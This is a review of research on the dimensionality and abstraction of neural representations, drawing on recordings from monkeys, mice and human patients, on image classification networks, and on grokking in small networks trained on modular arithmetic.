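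*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on mice that had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to find out which way to turn for a reward. On error trials, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area at the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or of the two cues than on correct trials. Inattention probably does not explain the drop, because the mice completed error trials about as quickly as correct ones, and the errors were scattered among correct trials.

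These comparisons remain correlations. Showing that a geometry causes correct choices would require changing it and observing what the animal then does.

### Before and after people infer a rule

Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after their monkeys were fully proficient, so their data cannot show whether the abstract format appeared with the first correct inference or after long practice. They also acknowledge that a monkey could pass the inference test by memorizing a large table of trial sequences, without representing context.

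*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of epilepsy patients who were new to a similar task and had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. The patients learned to press a left or right button for each of four images, and every 15 to 32 trials all the correct responses reversed without warning. A patient who has inferred the two contexts can update all four responses after one mistake.

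Seventeen patients completed 42 sessions, and the analysis included 36 of them. A session counted as showing inference if the patient was usually right on the first new image after the mistake that revealed a switch. In the other sessions, patients still learned the correct responses but had to relearn them image by image after each switch. Courellis also compared sessions matched for accuracy outside the inference trials and found the same neural differences.

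In the hippocampus, cross-condition generalization for context was at chance in sessions without inference and above chance in sessions with it. Shattering dimensionality also rose, from 0.57 to 0.62. The representation thus became both more abstract and, by this measure, higher-dimensional.

A decoder given only two of the images told the contexts apart with an average accuracy of 63% in sessions without inference and 67% in sessions with it, which was not a significant difference. But without inference, a change of context moved the representation of each image in a different direction. With inference, these directions were more parallel, so a context decoder trained on one image worked better on another. Context also raised or lowered single neurons' firing more consistently across the four images. On Courellis's scale of 0 to 4, the average consistency rose from 1.8 without inference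 to 2.9 with it.

The rise in shattering dimensionality is weaker evidence than the change in direction. Both shattering dimensionality values are close to the chance level of 0.5. The significance test treated the 35 splits as separate observations, although all of them came from the same eight conditions and the same neurons.

The patients' response to instructions gives the best evidence about timing. After the first session, each patient heard an explanation of the two contexts, and a second session with new images began about four minutes after the first ended. Five patients began to infer the context only after the explanation. In their hippocampus, context became decodable and abstract, and the share of neurons tuned to it rose from 8% to 18%. Four other patients still did not infer the context, and their hippocampal neurons showed no such change. The abstract format therefore appeared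 within minutes, and only in patients who used the rule. However, the groups were small and were defined by the patients' own behaviour, so a difference in memory or motivation could explain both the inference and the neural change.

Other recordings from patients suggest that human neurons mix context with content less than this account implies. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes patients who learned two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons while patients compared pictures to answer five different questions. Of these, 597 responded to the pictures and 200 to the question, and the two groups were largely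 separate.

Separate groups of neurons would produce the square described earlier, in which both variables are abstract. Bausch and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with an abstract format, but it gives less support to the nonlinear mixing that raises dimensionality. The tasks also differed in that the context reversed every correct response in the button task, whereas people can remember a story without changing how they recognize the person in it.

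### Recording from the first day of training

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded brain activity in two monkeys from their first session on a new task. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady while a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond) appeared. The exclusive-or of colour and shape determined whether a reward followed. The shapes could be narrow or broad, but their width did not affect the reward. As training went on, the monkeys increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning the rule.

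In the first of four training stages, a decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or from the neurons. By the last stage, colour, shape and width had become harder to read, but the exclusive-or had not. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the first principal direction's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47% to 58%. Cross-condition generalization for the exclusive-or rose strongly.

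In this task, however, the exclusive-or matched the expected reward, so a reward signal alone could have produced the result. A second experiment added pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. Each colour now indicated which of two rules would apply to the next shape. Wójcik and colleagues analysed the period before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether to expect a reward.

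A decoder fitted to tell the two rules apart with blue and green became better over training at doing so with pink and khaki. By the end, it was about as accurate as an ordinary decoder, whose accuracy had not changed. At first, a neuron's preference between the rules for one pair of colours was not significantly correlated with its preference for the other pair, but by the last stage the correlation was 0.37.

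Shattering dimensionality fell in this experiment too. The four colours could be split evenly in three ways: by the rule, by the pair of colours, and by the exclusive-or of the two. Dimensionality fell because the last two splits, which the monkeys did not need, became harder to read, while the rule stayed equally readable.

When the new colours first appeared, many neurons mainly distinguished them from familiar ones. The neurons' responses then became close to random mixtures of the three variables, and gradually came to depend mainly on the rule.

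Wójcik and colleagues also analysed older recordings from four monkeys, taken before and after the animals learned to judge whether two shapes matched. Correct answers earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched, so expected reward could not explain the difference between the neurons' responses to matching and non-matching pairs. Here too, learning moved the neurons' responses away from random mixing.

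Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before every session to find new neurons, so their data cannot show how any single neuron changed during training. The data for each stage of training come from a different sample of neurons, pooled from two animals. Pooling can also hide differences between animals. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* links differences in geometry to differences in how individual monkeys behave.

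The fall in dimensionality seems to contradict Rigotti and colleagues, who associated high dimensionality with correct performance. Wójcik and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Their monkeys were given the whole task at once, and the width of the shapes was never relevant. Other laboratories teach a task in parts, or alternate between blocks of trials in which different information matters. A monkey that will need information again in the next block has a reason to keep representing it.

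Low dimensionality may reflect pressure to save energy as well as the demands of the task. Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial networks on the reward rule, with the exclusive-or available as an input. When training penalized total activity, the units came to respond only to the exclusive-or. Without the penalty, they kept responding to random mixtures.

Shattering dimensionality rose in the human hippocampus and fell in the monkey prefrontal cortex, but cross-condition generalization for the relevant variable rose in both. The two studies differ in task as well as in brain area and species. The patients still needed to know which image they were seeing in both contexts, whereas the monkeys in the first experiment could discard colour and shape once they had combined them.

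The direction can also depend on when in a trial one measures brain activity. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first carried detailed information about the numbers and their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional form that generalized to new pairs of numbers. Averaging over the whole trial would combine these two stages.

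### How many directions an experiment can reveal

Once the overall average is subtracted, the average responses of N neurons to P conditions can span at most P − 1 dimensions, or N if that is smaller. The tasks with eight conditions could therefore reveal at most seven dimensions, however many the brain uses, and the 24 conditions that Rigotti and colleagues used could reveal at most 23. In these papers, a "high-dimensional" representation is one whose dimensionality is close to the limit set by the task.

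When researchers compute shattering dimensionality as an average accuracy, it also depends on the number of neurons. If a decoder has 62% accuracy on a split, ten times as many neurons, all equally informative and with independent noise, would raise that to about 83% without any change in the arrangement of the conditions. Values from studies with different numbers of neurons or amounts of noise are therefore not directly comparable.

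In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) raised both limits by recording about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice and showing 2,800 natural images twice each. To separate signal from noise, they found the principal directions of the responses to the first showing, then measured how much the responses to the two showings varied together along each direction. Noise that differed between showings averaged out.

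These are the mouse recordings mentioned earlier that gave an exponent near 1. If the variance fell exactly as 1/i over 2,800 directions, the first seven would carry about 30% of it and the first 23 about 44%. An experiment with few conditions could miss most of such a code.

Stringer and colleagues also proved that the spectrum cannot be much flatter if the code is smooth, meaning that small changes in an image cause only small changes in the response. If the inputs vary in d dimensions, a smooth code requires the exponent α to be greater than 1 + 2/d. For natural images, d is large and the limit is close to 1. The limit is 1.25 for images that vary in only eight dimensions and 1.5 for images that vary in four. When they showed the mice these simplified images, the spectrum became steeper, as the theory predicts. The visual cortex thus seemed to use nearly as many dimensions as smoothness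 allows.

Later analyses complicate this picture. The same responses have an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 150, far below both the number of images and the number of neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) used a different method to separate signal from noise and found that two power laws fit the spectrum better than one. The variance falls faster among the later directions than Stringer and colleagues had estimated, so the early directions carry a larger share of the signal. The estimates differ for the weakest directions, where signal is hard to tell from noise even with thousands of neurons and images.

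## Evidence from image and reasoning networks trained in controlled experiments

With artificial networks, unlike with brain recordings, researchers can record every unit for as many inputs as they like, and they can retrain the network after changing one thing about its training. The first results from these networks conflicted in much the same way as the brain recordings, and later experiments help explain why.

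### Two early findings that disagreed

In the first large comparison, networks with lower-dimensional representations in their last hidden layer made fewer mistakes on new photographs of the classes they had been trained on. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 networks already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In the last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension of about 2,000 training images ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152, the deepest network, to about 25 in AlexNet, the oldest. Intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

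A small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels could only memorize the labels. It fitted its training data perfectly, but the intrinsic dimension of its representations rose through the second half of the network, whereas it fell in a network trained on the true labels.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, another of the 14 networks, about 200 principal directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18. The representations therefore lay on a strongly curved surface. The number of principal directions also changed from layer to layer in much the same way whether or not the network had been trained, so counting them would not have revealed that the network had learned anything.

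Elmoznino and Bonner later reported the opposite, that image networks with higher-dimensional representations were better models of visual cortex and learned new categories better. In *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024) likewise found that networks and visual cortex share representations spanning thousands of dimensions.

The two counts for VGG-16 show that one network can fit both descriptions. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. Networks with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and to match visual cortex more closely. Both correlations weakened as the estimate used larger neighbourhoods of points. However, even the estimates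 from large neighbourhoods used distances between neighbours, so they do not test claims about the spectrum.

*Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier and more like a feature bank* reports that across 117 networks, the few-shot signal-to-noise ratio predicted how well a network matched human visual cortex better than manifold capacity or recognition accuracy. This favours the theory that dimensionality within classes helps. But the ratio also depends on the distances between classes, so dimensionality may not be the cause.

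All of these studies compare networks that differ in many ways. ResNet-152 is deeper than AlexNet and has a different design, and either difference could have lowered both its error and its intrinsic dimension.

### How many tasks it takes

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, controlled what their networks had to learn. They described each stimulus by five continuous variables, much as colour and shape might describe a berry. A first network scrambled these five numbers into a pattern of activity with a participation ratio of about 190. A linear decoder trained on this activity for half of the possible stimuli performed well on that half and much worse on the other.

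A second network received the scrambled activity and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task split the five-variable space in two with a random flat boundary. Johnston and Fusi then trained linear decoders on the network's last hidden layer to classify stimuli by new boundaries. They trained the decoders on stimuli from one half of the space and tested them on stimuli from the other half, which tests a form of cross-condition generalization for continuous variables.

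With one task, the representations collapsed onto a line and encoded little besides the answer to that task. With two, they spread mainly over a plane, and decoders for the original variables still performed poorly. Once there were more tasks than variables, the representations encoded the variables in an abstract format. With eight tasks, the decoders were more than 90% accurate in the held-out half of the space, although the network had never been trained to make the divisions they were making.

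The network computes each task's answer as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so training strengthens the directions in that layer that carry the answers. Fifteen unrelated answers would need fifteen directions, but if all fifteen depend on the same five variables through flat decision boundaries, about five directions can carry most of the information needed. In general, training on P tasks that depend on D variables strengthens about min(P, D) directions.

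In this experiment, generalization was poor when the dimensionality was about 190 and when the representation had collapsed onto a line. It was best when about five directions dominated, matching the number of variables the tasks shared. Johnston and Fusi knew that number because they had designed the tasks. Nobody knows it for a network trained on photographs or text, so a measured dimensionality cannot be compared with the best value.

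The tasks also have to be related. In another version, Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid of chambers and assigned a random answer to each chamber. Knowing the answers to one such task is little help in predicting the answers to another, so the network needed more directions as the number of tasks grew, and it developed no strongly abstract format. When the network learned 15 of the original tasks together with more than 45 grid tasks, it still developed the abstract format, with a smaller nonlinear component for the grid tasks. Bernardi and colleagues had found a similar mixture in monkeys.

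Abstract formats also appeared when the networks learned by trial and error from rewards, which took around ten tasks. The formats took 14 tasks to appear when each task applied to only part of the space.

### When each class shrinks to a point

The representations of a network trained only to sort images into classes can also collapse. Late in training, the representations of each class move closer to their average, and the averages become equally distant from one another. Researchers call this neural collapse. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), this arrangement is optimal for two common kinds of deep network when training includes a penalty on complexity.

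*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured collapse in each layer of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better for detecting images that belonged to no known class (correlation 0.77) but worse for training a classifier on new classes (correlation −0.60). Collapse pulls images of the same class into tight clusters, which leaves empty space where unfamiliar images stand out but discards variation that new classes may depend on.

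Layers near the output collapse most, but they also differ from earlier layers in other ways, so these correlations do not show that collapse causes the harm. Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of the network whose layers rescaled activity differently. Both misclassified about 12.5% of new images from the 100 known classes. On eight datasets of new classes, the version with less collapse had an average error of 41.9%, against 52.0% for the other. The rescaling method could still have affected transfer directly, because one method relies on averages over a batch of images, and these averages change when the images do.

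Harun and colleagues then built a network with weak collapse in its main part and strong collapse near the output. They used a penalty in the main part to push each representation away from its nearest neighbour, and added layers with fixed weights near the output to encourage collapse. The last column of the table gives the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

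| Representation | Collapse score (lower means stronger collapse) | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Modified network, main part | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Modified network, added layers | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The modified network was about as accurate on the known classes as the ordinary one, so a single network can keep the variation needed for new classes in one layer and discard it in another. But the benefit for new classes varied with the architecture. In a small vision transformer (an image network built like a language model), the same changes lowered the error on new classes by only 0.05 percentage points.

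### Forecasting transfer at equal accuracy

Choosing among trained networks requires a measure that works across networks as well as across layers. Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each kind, they used two training algorithms and 16 combinations of settings, each with three random starts. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a companion collection whose classes differ from those in CIFAR-10.

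Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the ten known classes could perform very differently on the new ones. Test accuracy on the known classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor of these differences, and the geometry of the known classes was a much better one. Networks whose classes had a lower effective dimension D and a lower utility Ψ, two of the quantities in the capacity formula, transferred worse. The participation ratio within classes was also a strong predictor, while the neural-collapse score and a threshold-based count of directions were less consistent.

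The pattern held for both training algorithms, networks of several depths, and a second set of new classes from ImageNet. The forecasts required no images of the new classes, and they worked whether Chou and colleagues measured the geometry on training or test images.

This is the opposite of what Ansuini and colleagues found. Chou and colleagues suggest that when two networks are equally accurate, the more compressed one has specialized in fewer features, some of which may be shortcuts. For example, a network might recognize cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow stands on a beach. The fall in utility fits this account, because utility drops when classes shrink without becoming easier to separate. But the experiments measured only how well the networks transferred and did not identify any shortcuts. The training settings could also have changed transfer and dimensionality separately.

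### Choosing between two released versions

Chou and colleagues next tried the two markers, D and Ψ, on public models. The PyTorch library offers two versions of each of 20 image architectures, both trained on ImageNet. The newer version is always more accurate on ImageNet. They compared the versions on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They predicted which version would do better only when both markers were higher in the same version by more than the measurement error.

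The named version was better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%. For RegNet-Y 400MF, the newer version had higher ImageNet accuracy than the older one (75.8% versus 74.1%), but a lower D (9.2 versus 11.0) and lower accuracy on aircraft (22.4% versus 38.3%).

The two percentages cover different sets of models. The 126 comparisons come from testing 14 pairs on nine collections. The markers favoured the older version in 13 of these pairs and the newer version in one, Wide ResNet-50-2. (Chou and colleagues write of 15 pairs, but their table lists 14, and 15 would make 135 comparisons.) The 37.22% corresponds to 67 out of 180 comparisons, which cover all 20 pairs on nine collections. ImageNet accuracy does slightly worse on the 14 pairs alone, according to a count from their table.

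| Rule for choosing a version | Correct on the 14 pairs |
|---|---|
| Higher D and Ψ | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy, which is always the newer version | 40 of 126 (32%) |
| Always the older version | 85 of 126 (67%) |

The last row is a harder test for the markers. They favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 pairs, so their lead over a rule that ignores geometry comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50-2. The markers were also informative in the six pairs where they favoured neither version, since the older and newer versions did about equally well there.

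The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family of networks, RegNet. The markers were right on only one collection out of nine for the largest vision transformer, and on four out of nine for the next largest. Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so the result does not depend on the theory behind D and Ψ. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, the two versions reached similar accuracy.

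### New rules in old directions

Shang and colleagues tested their extension of the few-shot theory on abstract rules rather than on categories recognized by visible features, such as kinds of flower. Each input was a row of three panels containing simple shapes, and each row followed one of 40 rules. The researchers trained the networks to name 35 of the rules and withheld the other five. In the test, a network received a sample row that followed one of the withheld rules and had to choose which of two other rows followed the same rule. It chose the row whose representation was closer to the sample's.

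All four architectures beat chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which applies a shared module to relations among different attributes, such as shape and size, performed best. On 13 pairs of rules that 25 people also attempted, the SCL's error was 26.8%, compared with 27.0% for the people.

The few-shot formula predicted the networks' errors closely, but dimensionality alone did not. Training raised the dimensionality of the withheld rules in the three weaker networks and lowered it in SCL. SCL did best because training moved the centres of the withheld rules much farther apart relative to each rule's spread, which more than made up for the drop in dimensionality.

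The increase in distance and the loss of dimensions seem to have the same cause. The representations of the 35 trained rules occupied about 35 directions, and during training SCL placed a growing share of the withheld rules' variation in those directions. Because these directions separate rules well, the withheld rules moved apart, but they also lost variation in other directions. A new rule that depended on something irrelevant to all 35 trained rules would probably benefit little from this compression.

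The strength of the squeezing varied widely across networks, though Shang and colleagues present it as a general mechanism. The correlation between how well the withheld rules were separated and what share of their variance lay inside the trained subspace was 0.90 in SCL, 0.38 in a vision transformer and close to zero in ResNet-50.

They also used the theory as a training objective. Instead of teaching SCL to name the rules, they trained it to increase the signal-to-noise ratio for every pair of trained rules (a, b), by minimizing

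loss = sum over pairs of exp(−SNR_a)

The exponential gives most weight to the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Training SCL this way made its rules higher-dimensional than ordinary training did, and less of their variation lay along the line between the centres. Its error on the withheld rules averaged 16.2% over 15 choices of which rules to withhold, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error after ordinary training. A third objective, which pulls the members of each class towards their average, also produced high dimensionality, but it left the centres closest together and gave an error of 22.7%. Both objectives raised dimensionality without measurably improving on ordinary training.

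### What reverses the relationship

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer, because the same training can look like expansion in one layer and compression in another. In most of the networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension of a single class rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20–40% of the layers and then fell steadily. In VGG-16, training raised this dimension in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. Shang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the participation ratio across the layers of ResNet-50 and SCL.

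Ansuini and colleagues identified one cause of the early rise by adding a random brightness to each picture of a digit. The brightness varied so much that it reduced the intrinsic dimension of the pictures from about 13 to about 3. The first layers of a network trained on these pictures raised it again, apparently by removing the variation in brightness, which was irrelevant to identifying the digit. A rise in dimensionality can therefore be a step towards a more abstract representation.

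The kind of change between training and testing also matters. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images from the same ten classes with noise, fog and other corruptions added. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work, and the link between compression and failure disappeared. The results for the released models may reflect the same distinction. In ten of the 13 pairs where the markers favoured the older version, the newer one was better at recognizing breeds of cats and dogs, and ImageNet contains many breeds of dog. Among the same 13 pairs, the older version was better at recognizing aircraft in all ten that were not transformers.

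Whether lower or higher dimensionality appears better also depends on how much the networks differ in accuracy. Untrained networks represent each class in many dimensions and generalize poorly, because the variation within a class reflects the raw image more than features that distinguish classes. Learning to classify removes much of this variation. Comparisons that include weak and strong networks therefore tend to link low dimensionality with better performance, as in Ansuini and colleagues' study, where top-5 errors ranged from about 6% to over 20%. Among networks that have already learned the classes about equally well, further compression mostly reduces transfer.

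These two effects make a fall in dimensionality during training hard to interpret without also tracking accuracy. Dimensionality can also change direction within a single run. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the intrinsic dimension of its last hidden layer dropped sharply at first and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting.

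## Evidence from networks that generalize long after memorizing

Some small networks fit their training data long before they generalize. They answer every training example correctly after a few hundred or a few thousand steps (weight updates) but keep failing on new examples. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. They can see when generalization happens, so they can check whether dimensionality changes before, during or after it.

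### A task with a known solution

Most grokking experiments use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 95 + 4 gives 2. There are 97² = 9,409 possible sums. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on 30% of the sums and tested them on the rest. All 30 memorized their training sums within 250 steps. Test accuracy later reached 95% in 29 of them, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. A change that comes with memorization should therefore occur at about the same step in every run, while the timing of a change that comes with generalization should vary between runs.

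Researchers also know how these networks solve the task. The network places each number a at an angle on a circle,

θ_a = 2πka/97

where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past 96 leads back to 0, as the task requires. The network can obtain the combined angle from products, since

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

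and the right answer is the number whose own angle matches the result.

In these transformers, about four frequencies accounted for 90% of the periodic structure in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each number. Each frequency corresponds to a circle, which spans two directions, so four frequencies should need about eight directions. When Mehendale and Chopra removed the weaker directions of the matrix, keeping an average of 7.7 directions was enough to preserve 99% of the test accuracy.

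Memorizing the sums one by one does not require so few directions. If the 97 answers formed equally distant clusters, as in neural collapse, the clusters would span 96 directions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that a low-dimensional arrangement is optimal for modular addition because the rule has few dimensions. This makes modular addition a favourable case for the idea that learning an abstract rule lowers dimensionality.

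### Intrinsic dimension falls as accuracy rises

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division. They varied the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and usually makes grokking happen sooner. They then applied TwoNN to the last layer's representations of held-out examples.

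In the runs that generalized, intrinsic dimension dropped suddenly as accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in these runs and 16.16 in the runs that did not generalize within 40,000 steps. In some slow runs, though, the dimension spiked as accuracy began to rise before falling below its earlier level. Measuring only during the spike would have made generalization appear to raise dimensionality.

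*Less is More* shows that the drop is also visible without held-out data. Its networks were trained on 10% to 50% of the sums in addition modulo 197, with five runs for each amount. The local intrinsic dimension of the training data rose in every group during the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the runs that generalized, including all those trained on more than 20% of the sums. Networks trained on 10% or 15% still failed on new sums after 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after that initial rise. Training accuracy was almost perfect in every group, so it could not have distinguished them.

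In the results, the drop in dimension coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, both on average and in individual runs, although the paper's abstract presents it as a predictor of grokking. The drop therefore marked generalization already under way and gave no advance warning. The groups that failed to generalize also had the least training data, so the comparison does not show whether the dimension would stay flat in a run that failed for another reason.

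### Before or after?

Two studies from July 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about when dimensionality changes relative to generalization. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which lack a transformer's attention mechanism, on addition modulo 97. The participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer fell to half its initial value at about 15,000–25,000 steps, and the networks generalized at about 250,000–500,000 steps. The gap averaged 264,000 steps across the four of five runs that generalized. Kazanskii concludes that a collapse in dimensionality consistently precedes grokking.

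*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix in MLPs that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59. The rank was still falling when test accuracy reached 90%, and it took another 17,000–18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. In the networks that generalized fastest on addition, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The rank measured at the transition to generalization was typically three to five times its final value in the MLPs, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

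The two studies measured different things. Kazanskii measured the network's representations of pairs of numbers after several layers of processing. Truong measured weights, although each row of the embedding matrix is also the representation of a single number before any processing. The embeddings in Kazanskii's addition networks had only 8 units, so their rank could not have fallen from 50 to 7. Parts of the same network can also change at different times. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, the final classifier learns a low-rank code first, the embeddings then align with it, and the network can generalize perfectly only after that.

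The definitions of the event also differ, so the same curve can have an event before generalization under one definition and after it under the other. Suppose a measure starts at 60, falls to 30 at step 20,000, is at 20 when the network generalizes at step 300,000, and levels off at 5 by step 330,000. Kazanskii dates the event to when the measure has halved, which is 280,000 steps before generalization. Truong dates it to when only 10% of the drop after generalization remains. Here that means a value of 6.5, reached almost 30,000 steps after generalization.

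Truong looks for this moment only after generalization, so the lag cannot be negative. The lag also depends on how much of the drop is allowed to remain. It is about 11,000 steps at 20% and about 25,000 at 5%. Similarly, Kazanskii reports both the early halving and a sharp drop in the deepest layer near the moment of generalization. Timing the later drop would leave little of the 264,000-step lead.

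An early fall in effective rank may also have nothing to do with generalization. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, weight decay alone lowered the effective rank of one weight matrix to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later generalized. They therefore measured the fall in rank only after step 4,000. A second fall closely followed generalization and was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. When this fall began, accuracy had already reached 34% on average.

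Truong, Truong and colleagues had reported an earlier signal in April 2026, in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measured the entropy used to calculate effective rank and divided it by its maximum possible value. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer, this normalized entropy fell below 0.609 in the last hidden layer an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. In a layer of 128 units, 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19.

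| Measure | Event | Test accuracy that counts as generalization | Timing of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer, MLP | Halves from its initial value | 99.9% of training accuracy | About 264,000 steps before |
| Normalized entropy of the last hidden layer, transformer | Falls below 0.609 | 99% | About 1,020 steps before |
| Effective rank of a weight matrix, transformer | Falls most steeply | 95% | About 900 steps after |
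| Effective rank of the embedding matrix, MLP | Settles near its final value | 90% | About 17,000–18,000 steps after |

The accuracy thresholds widen the disagreement, because a stricter threshold makes generalization appear later. This matters most for the two middle rows, where the gaps are small. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy took several thousand steps to rise from 10% to 95%.

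### Normalization changes the order

Truong also tested how much the design of the network affects timing, using the share of compression complete when the network generalizes:

share = (initial rank − rank at generalization) / (initial rank − final rank)

In a transformer without LayerNorm, the share was 0.87. Adding only LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activities to a standard mean and variance for each input, lowered the share to 0.25. In an MLP, the share was 0.66. The experiment used few runs, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact values.

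Truong had proposed in advance that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings. A simpler normalization that removed only the sensitivity to scale left the share at 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation.

LayerNorm does not seem to explain the disagreement with Kazanskii. Kazanskii's MLPs also used it, and if it delayed compression there too, it would make an early collapse less likely. Differences in what the studies measured and in the definitions they used explain more of the disagreement.

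Some networks generalized with little or no compression by these measures. Truong held the total size of the weights at several fixed levels. At the lowest level, the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new sums, but the embedding's effective rank stayed near 42. At the next level, accuracy reached 100% and the rank eventually fell to about 12. The ranks at these two levels were 46 and 48 when the networks first generalized, so measuring rank then could not have shown which networks would compress.

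Mehendale and Chopra found something similar in an MLP. As its test accuracy rose from 37% to 95%, the effective rank of its first-layer weights stayed near 116 out of a possible 128. The rank fell to 104 much later, and how far it fell depended on the optimizer's settings.

### Forcing dimensionality down

Timing alone cannot show whether compression helps a network generalize. Kazanskii tested this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

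loss = task loss + w × (λ_(d+1) + λ_(d+2) + … + λₙ)

The bracket contains the variances along every principal direction after the first d, and Kazanskii summed this term over the hidden layers. The network can therefore use d directions without penalty, but variance in any other direction adds to the penalty. Kazanskii raised the weight w gradually from zero, usually starting at step 2,000 for MLPs, to give the network time to memorize first.

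On modular addition, the average time to generalize fell from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a 52-fold speed-up. The 362,100-step average includes one run that never generalized, which was counted as 500,000 steps. The best speed-up was 39-fold on modular division, but only 1.5- to 2-fold for transformers on three tasks.

Severe compression worked less well. With 2, 4 or 8 free directions, the MLPs took an average of 15,000–18,000 steps to learn addition, with wide variation, compared with 7,000–8,000 steps with 16, 32 or 64 directions. For addition, the penalty worked best when it started between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Starting it at step 500 or step 8,000 roughly tripled the average number of steps. The best starting time depends on the task, since step 1,000 gave the lowest average for modular division.

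The penalty could also hinder generalization in wider transformers. Every run generalized without it, but when it left only four directions free, two of five runs generalized at a width of 64 units and one of five at 128.

### Lower dimensionality or general shrinkage?

The speed-up may not have come from using fewer directions. Leaving 64 directions free worked as well as leaving 16, although it kept the hidden layers higher-dimensional. The penalty is also a sum of variances, so a network can reduce it by shrinking its activity. Halving every activity would cut the penalty to a quarter and leave the participation ratio unchanged. LayerNorm limits this, but it commonly includes a learned scaling factor after the normalization, which could still shrink the activity. Penalizing variance in all directions would help show whether fewer directions or smaller activity caused the speed-up, but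 Kazanskii's sweeps always left at least two directions free.

Stronger weight decay alone produced much of the benefit. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the average time to generalize to 27,200 steps, about 13 times faster than the baseline, though runs varied widely. The penalty was only about four times as fast as this setting, so the 52-fold speedup partly reflects a slow baseline.

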